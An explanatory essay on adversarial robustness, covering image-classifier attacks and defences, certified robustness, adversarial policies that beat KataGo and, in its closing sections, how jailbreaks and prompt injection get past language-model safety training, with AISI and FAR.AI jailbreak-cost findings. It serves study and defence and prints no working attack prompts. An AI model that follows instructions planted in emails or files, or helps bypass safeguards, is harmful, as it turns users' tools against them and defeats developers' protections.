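Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls. A network that learns to classify slightly altered versions of its training images correctly may still misclassify altered versions of new ones.

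Adversarial training works better with more images, and most of the extra ones now come from generative models. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a network trained only on real CIFAR-10 images was 56.9% accurate under 40-step PGD, and training with 90% generated images raised this to 73.8%. Stutz and colleagues had found that more data did not make ordinary networks robust to pixel attacks, so the extra data seem to help because adversarial training uses the area around each image.

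Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far scale could take this. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. With one good generator, the best use of ten times as much computing power was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and train it on about 2.7 times as many images.

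They used these fits to guide the training of a larger network on 300 million generated images. It reached 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, three points above the previous record. But the fitted curve levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top processors of the time. This is up to a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

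A small study with people estimated that humans would also score only about 90% on the attacked images. In the other 10% or so, the attack had altered the picture so that its original label no longer described it well. A target of 100% is therefore wrong at this budget. However, the 90% does not measure how well people resist attacks, because the attack had optimised the images to fool the network rather than people.

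Later gains were small. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Trained with five times as many passes through the data as their standard runs, it reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on clean images. The current leader, at 75.28% robust accuracy, uses Bartoldson's network design and modifies the network's internal features after training.

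### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Salvatore and colleagues point out that these figures are upper bounds. They are most likely to be too high when a defence hides the gradient without removing the errors.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a pixel moved from 0.44 to 0.46 rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4. As with PixelDefend, an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient.

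In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these used steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding, while others added randomness or ran such long computations that the gradient vanished. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

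The warning signs in their paper include a one-step attack beating a repeated one and, as happened with the Inception v3 network, a black-box attack beating a white-box one. A defence is also suspect if it survives an attack that can change the input without limit. Mądry and colleagues give the example of Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have been weak.

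AutoAttack catches many such cases, partly because it includes Square Attack, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes. The testing tool described in *Auto-ART* (2026) checks for the problem directly, and it flagged 11 of 12 setups known to hide their gradients. But a standard set of attacks can't cover every defence, so a new kind of defence still needs an attack designed for it.

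Some researchers hope to learn more by watching a PGD attack at each step instead of recording only its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this with small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training and two had PGD training with different budgets. The table shows their accuracy under 20-step PGD with three random starts:

| Training | Clean | Attack at ε = 0.1 | Attack at ε = 0.2 |
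|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

During the attack, the average loss rose almost identically for the two PGD-trained networks, ending at about 0.39 for one and 0.44 for the other. Durgule concludes that similar loss curves can hide a 60-point difference in robust accuracy. But the curves were recorded at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so they were not misleading at that budget. The 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. The table gives a better reason for caution, because testing only at ε = 0.1 would have made the two networks look almost equally robust.

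### Robustness to one set of changes

Durgule's middle row also shows a limit of adversarial training. Adversarial training adds one chosen set of altered images to the training distribution, and a slightly larger change can fall outside that set. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same problem on ImageNet, where training with a fixed ε made networks robust only to that ε, so they varied ε at random from image to image.

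Robustness under one norm also doesn't guarantee robustness under another. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot. *Auto-ART* tested ten robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that their worst result across several norms was, on average, 23.5 percentage points worse than their result for a single norm.

Reznik and colleagues went beyond small perturbations. They used an image generator to make pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures for pairs of their four networks, and ten people chose between the two labels for each one. The networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

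Much of that result follows from the experiment's design. When two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the four scores had to average 50%. The experiment did show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Some of the gap may still come from weaknesses that all these networks share with the original four, but an attacker with a surrogate model relies on such shared weaknesses.

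Adversarial training also leaves most of the space far from the data untouched. The perceptual-manifold study found that even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks confidently accept a far wider range of images than people would.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same design where possible, and the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary figure from an older training recipe.

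Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that making a classifier robust unavoidably loses some accuracy. In an example with the same structure as theirs, one feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 400 features each average 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the 400 weak features is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 reverses all the weak averages, and the classifier is then wrong 99.997% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Any accuracy above 95% therefore has to come from features the attacker can reverse.

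This shows that the trade-off is necessary for some data, but photographs may be different. If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the budget, a classifier could label every image's whole neighbourhood correctly without losing accuracy. Pang and colleagues (2022) also argued that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled if researchers defined robustness properly. Bartoldson's altered pictures complicate this argument, since some changes within the 8/255 budget alter what people see.

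Training methods have improved clean and robust accuracy together. Wu's transformer was 8.5 points more accurate than Mądry's network on clean images and far more robust. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a smaller improvement over standard adversarial training on ImageNet, where its method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. This shows that standard adversarial training lost more accuracy than necessary, though robustness may still reduce clean accuracy. At least part of the observed loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training, but no robust network on the leaderboard matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

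### A certificate from random noise

A mathematical certificate avoids the arms race over attacks, because it rules out every change within a stated set, including those that no known attack would find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for a network of any design:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
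2. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the limit for the two spheres. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

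To see why this works, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. An attack moves the centre of the cloud by a distance r. In the worst case, the top label covers everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. To contain 90% of the cloud, this boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the cloud towards it by r brings it r/σ standard deviations closer, so the top label's share becomes

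Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

A movement of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a movement of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another label could have an equal share. No other arrangement of the labels makes the share fall faster, so the certificate holds however the network labels the points inside the cloud.

The certificate applies to the vote, and the original network may still be easy to fool. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. With 100,000 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which makes the vote less accurate. Engineers therefore usually train the network on noisy images first.

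A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally, each value can change by about 3 of the 255 grey levels, compared with the usual test budget of 8. In an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, each can change by less than half a level. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. That budget is much smaller than the one in the AutoAttack results, so the 49% isn't comparable with 62.12%.

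### Checking every input in a region

Formal verification proves properties of a network without sampling inputs. For a classifier, the property is usually that no input within ε of a given image receives a different label. An attack can disprove this by finding such an input, but showing that none exists requires a proof.

One approach calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a network has one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and a score of

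ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) − 0.1

The first unit ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. Combining the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest gives a lower bound on the score of 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, so this method can't prove that the score stays positive. But both units depend on the same x, so those two values can't occur together. Both units stay switched on throughout the range, and the first is always 0.2 higher than the second, so the score is always exactly 0.1.

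An exact verifier keeps track of such connections. It splits the problem into cases according to which units are on or off, and the network is linear in each case. With 30 units that could be either, there may be about a billion cases, and large networks have far more units. Verifiers therefore combine loose ranges, which are quick to compute, with selective splitting. Training a network to have tight ranges makes the proof easier, but it restricts the functions the network can learn and usually lowers its accuracy.

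Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers could certify robustness to small perturbations on MNIST, but that strong guarantees for ImageNet seemed out of reach. Randomised smoothing later provided certificates on ImageNet, though only statistical ones and for small changes. When a verifier can't decide every image, its result and an attack's together bound the true robust accuracy. If the verifier proves that 50% of test images are safe and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%.

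### What no certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. In the clean-label poisoning example, the classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a fish as a dog. A verifier could certify this label, which would show only that the attack withstands small changes to the photograph.

The proof also covers only a specified set of changes. A sticker that covers a tenth of an ImageNet photograph and changes each colour value there by 0.5 alters the image by a Euclidean distance of about 61, nearly a hundred times the radius of 0.64. Researchers can specify other sets, such as small rotations or a limited number of keywords added to a PDF, but each needs its own proof. A proof about Magika's classifier would not have covered how Gmail used a file's extension to choose a scanner.

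Certificates around known images also provide little assurance about unfamiliar inputs. Even if a verifier certified every change of up to 8/255 around all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, the certified regions would fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the space of possible images. An attacker who can submit random static or an evolved pattern can choose any image outside those regions.

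## Does much broader training remove the problem?

Certificates and adversarial training mostly protect the area around known examples. A capable enough system, trained on enough varied data, might have no weak region left for an attacker to find. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs play far better than people and can generate as much training data as their developers can afford. Language models are another good test because developers train them on vast collections of text about almost every subject.

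### Why self-play leaves some positions almost unvisited

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

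KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimate of the chance of winning towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then plays the next games. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

KataGo's current public training run has produced 106 million games and 5.4 billion rows of training data since 2020. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even if every row were a different position, the run would have covered fewer than one in 10¹⁶². Most of the missing positions would never arise between sensible players, so the gap is not a problem in itself, but an attacker can choose moves that sensible players wouldn't.

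Suppose a formation arises only if one player makes ten particular moves, and the network would choose each of them 5% of the time. Self-play would produce the formation about once in ten trillion games, so it would almost certainly not appear in 106 million games. An opponent who makes the ten moves on purpose can produce it in every game, unless KataGo's replies prevent it.

In self-play, both sides also make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, neither side tries to capture it, so few games end in a way that would correct the rating.

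Self-play can create similar gaps in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. Neither player could see where the other was, and the program relied on both moving clockwise around each other.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

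Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to look for such gaps. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters or gradients. The training worked as follows:

1. Start the adversary with random parameters and let it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
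3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, move to a later version, and then let KataGo search more.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

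They repeated the attack against this patched version, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. It won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

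The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. Giving the adversary more than 600 search visits did not help it, which suggests that it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

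### The ring-shaped group

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

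KataGo's developer already knew about the misjudgement. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer wrote that around 2020 or 2021 he had found the same error in other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF. When he edited positions one stone at a time, the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed a ring, but not when a group merely surrounded another.

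He blamed convolutional networks, which pass information across the board step by step between neighbouring points. They seem to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule fails when the group forms a ring. He acknowledged that this was unproven. All these programs had also learned by self-play, so the shared error could come from the type of network, the training method or both.

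### Three defences against the ring attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer added the missing positions to the training distribution by starting 0.08% of self-play games with the ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

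For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it played at the level of top humans. The table shows how new attackers performed against each defence. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

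| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
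| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so even the smallest search in the table makes KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents.

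In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

The defences worked much better against attacks that KataGo had already trained against. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, beat that network by changing the shape of the ring and the surrounding stones. A person would find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The network apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily.

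More search helped, but unevenly. Raising the defender's search eightfold cut the newly trained attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, while the original KataGo still lost most games with over 2,000 times as much search. KataGo's developer noticed that training first corrected the network's evaluations of positions shortly before the capture and only slowly corrected those of earlier positions, which may explain the difference. A search can avoid the capture if it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. If the network misjudges those later positions too, more search mostly repeats the error.

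The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is also a cause, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

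### Go results since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They started 720 games for each network from positions in which a ring had already begun to form. The original adversary won 70.4% of its games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. They did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, although retraining had defeated the earlier defences.

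Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The convolutional network still lost most of its games, so self-play can't be the only cause either. Human games probably contain few such rings too.

KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The new networks are stronger, but KataGo's published ratings come only from games between its own networks, so a weakness they all share might not show up in the ratings.

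People may also still be able to win with the ring attack. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that a person could beat the best Go programs by pretending to be a hopeless player and making chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones. His remarks, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), are anecdotal.

Ordinary strong play achieves much less. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently didn't use an adversarial strategy.

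### Abilities that reach further than safeguards

Language models learn from much more varied material than a Go program does. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Developers then use far fewer examples to train it to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets around this safety training is called a jailbreak.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. A model may understand a request in an unusual form because its pretraining included similar text, but answer it because its safety training included none.

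Suppose a model understands requests in 100 forms, and its refusals generalize to 80 of them. An attacker needs only one of the other 20. If a larger model understands 150 forms and its refusals generalize to 130, the unprotected share falls from 20% to 13%, but the attacker still has 20 forms to choose from. More pretraining could even increase the number of unprotected forms if safety training doesn't keep up.

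The other reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can word a request so that the first aim outweighs the second. The wording can be ordinary, so a check for unfamiliar inputs might not flag it.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this two-part account a prominent hypothesis, but says researchers still don't understand well enough why particular attacks succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the mismatch explanation by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, and reports that the results support it. A combination is less likely to resemble anything in the safety training, but it may also put more pressure on the model to be helpful, so this kind of test can't fully separate the two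 causes.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that also accept images, applies the same two explanations to these models. Images give an attacker more options because text-only safety examples may not prepare a model for the same request in a picture. An attacker can also change pixels in tiny steps, which suits the gradient attacks described earlier. CLIP, which was trained on both pictures and text, is confident about many meaningless images.

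### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Some attacks on language models can work even when the input is familiar and the user's request is harmless. An assistant that reads emails, web pages or files receives their contents as text, along with the user's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions for the assistant in an email, web page or file, and the assistant may follow them.

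A prompt injection can be a short, grammatical sentence similar to millions of others in the training data. It is an attack because it comes from someone with no right to give the model instructions. Training on more text would make the sentence more familiar to the model but wouldn't help establish who wrote it. An out-of-distribution detector can't establish that either. Developers have to teach the model to treat instructions differently according to their source, or limit what it can do after reading untrusted text.

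Attackers already use the technique. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing text about nuclear weapons, meant to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The attackers probably hoped that the subject would make a tool refuse to continue. If so, they were exploiting a safeguard that worked as its developers intended.

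### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI says it found them in every system it had tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

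Seven hours is an obstacle for a casual user but only a day's work for an expert. Attackers can also reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so each harmful answer may take little effort.

Protection also varies within a single model. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so the 30-fold difference must come from how its developers protected each subject. Models with public parameters were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

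A more recent test found large differences between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit that helped develop the Go attacks, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

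The two models that resisted attack are a sign of progress since AISI's tests, although the testers and methods differed. As with image classifiers, a better attack may still succeed. The test also covered subjects that developers have particular reason to guard, so the same models may be easier to jailbreak for other harmful requests.

### Scale, safety work and longer reasoning

Davies also compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on capability tests. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement to effort and investment, including extra training for robustness and separate classifiers that screen for harmful conversations. Because these classifiers are outside the model, a system can become harder to misuse while the model itself keeps much the same weaknesses.

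This fits the Go results. KataGo's superhuman strength didn't protect it, and training against the ring attack made new attacks harder to develop but didn't prevent them.

The effect of longer reasoning is harder to measure in language models than in Go, where researchers can give the same network more search and count its losses. AISI and FAR.AI compared models that differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from their results how much reasoning contributes. If reasoning works like search in Go, more of it should help when it leads the model to restate a disguised request in a form that its safety training covers. It would help much less if the model failed to recognise the request as harmful however it was worded.
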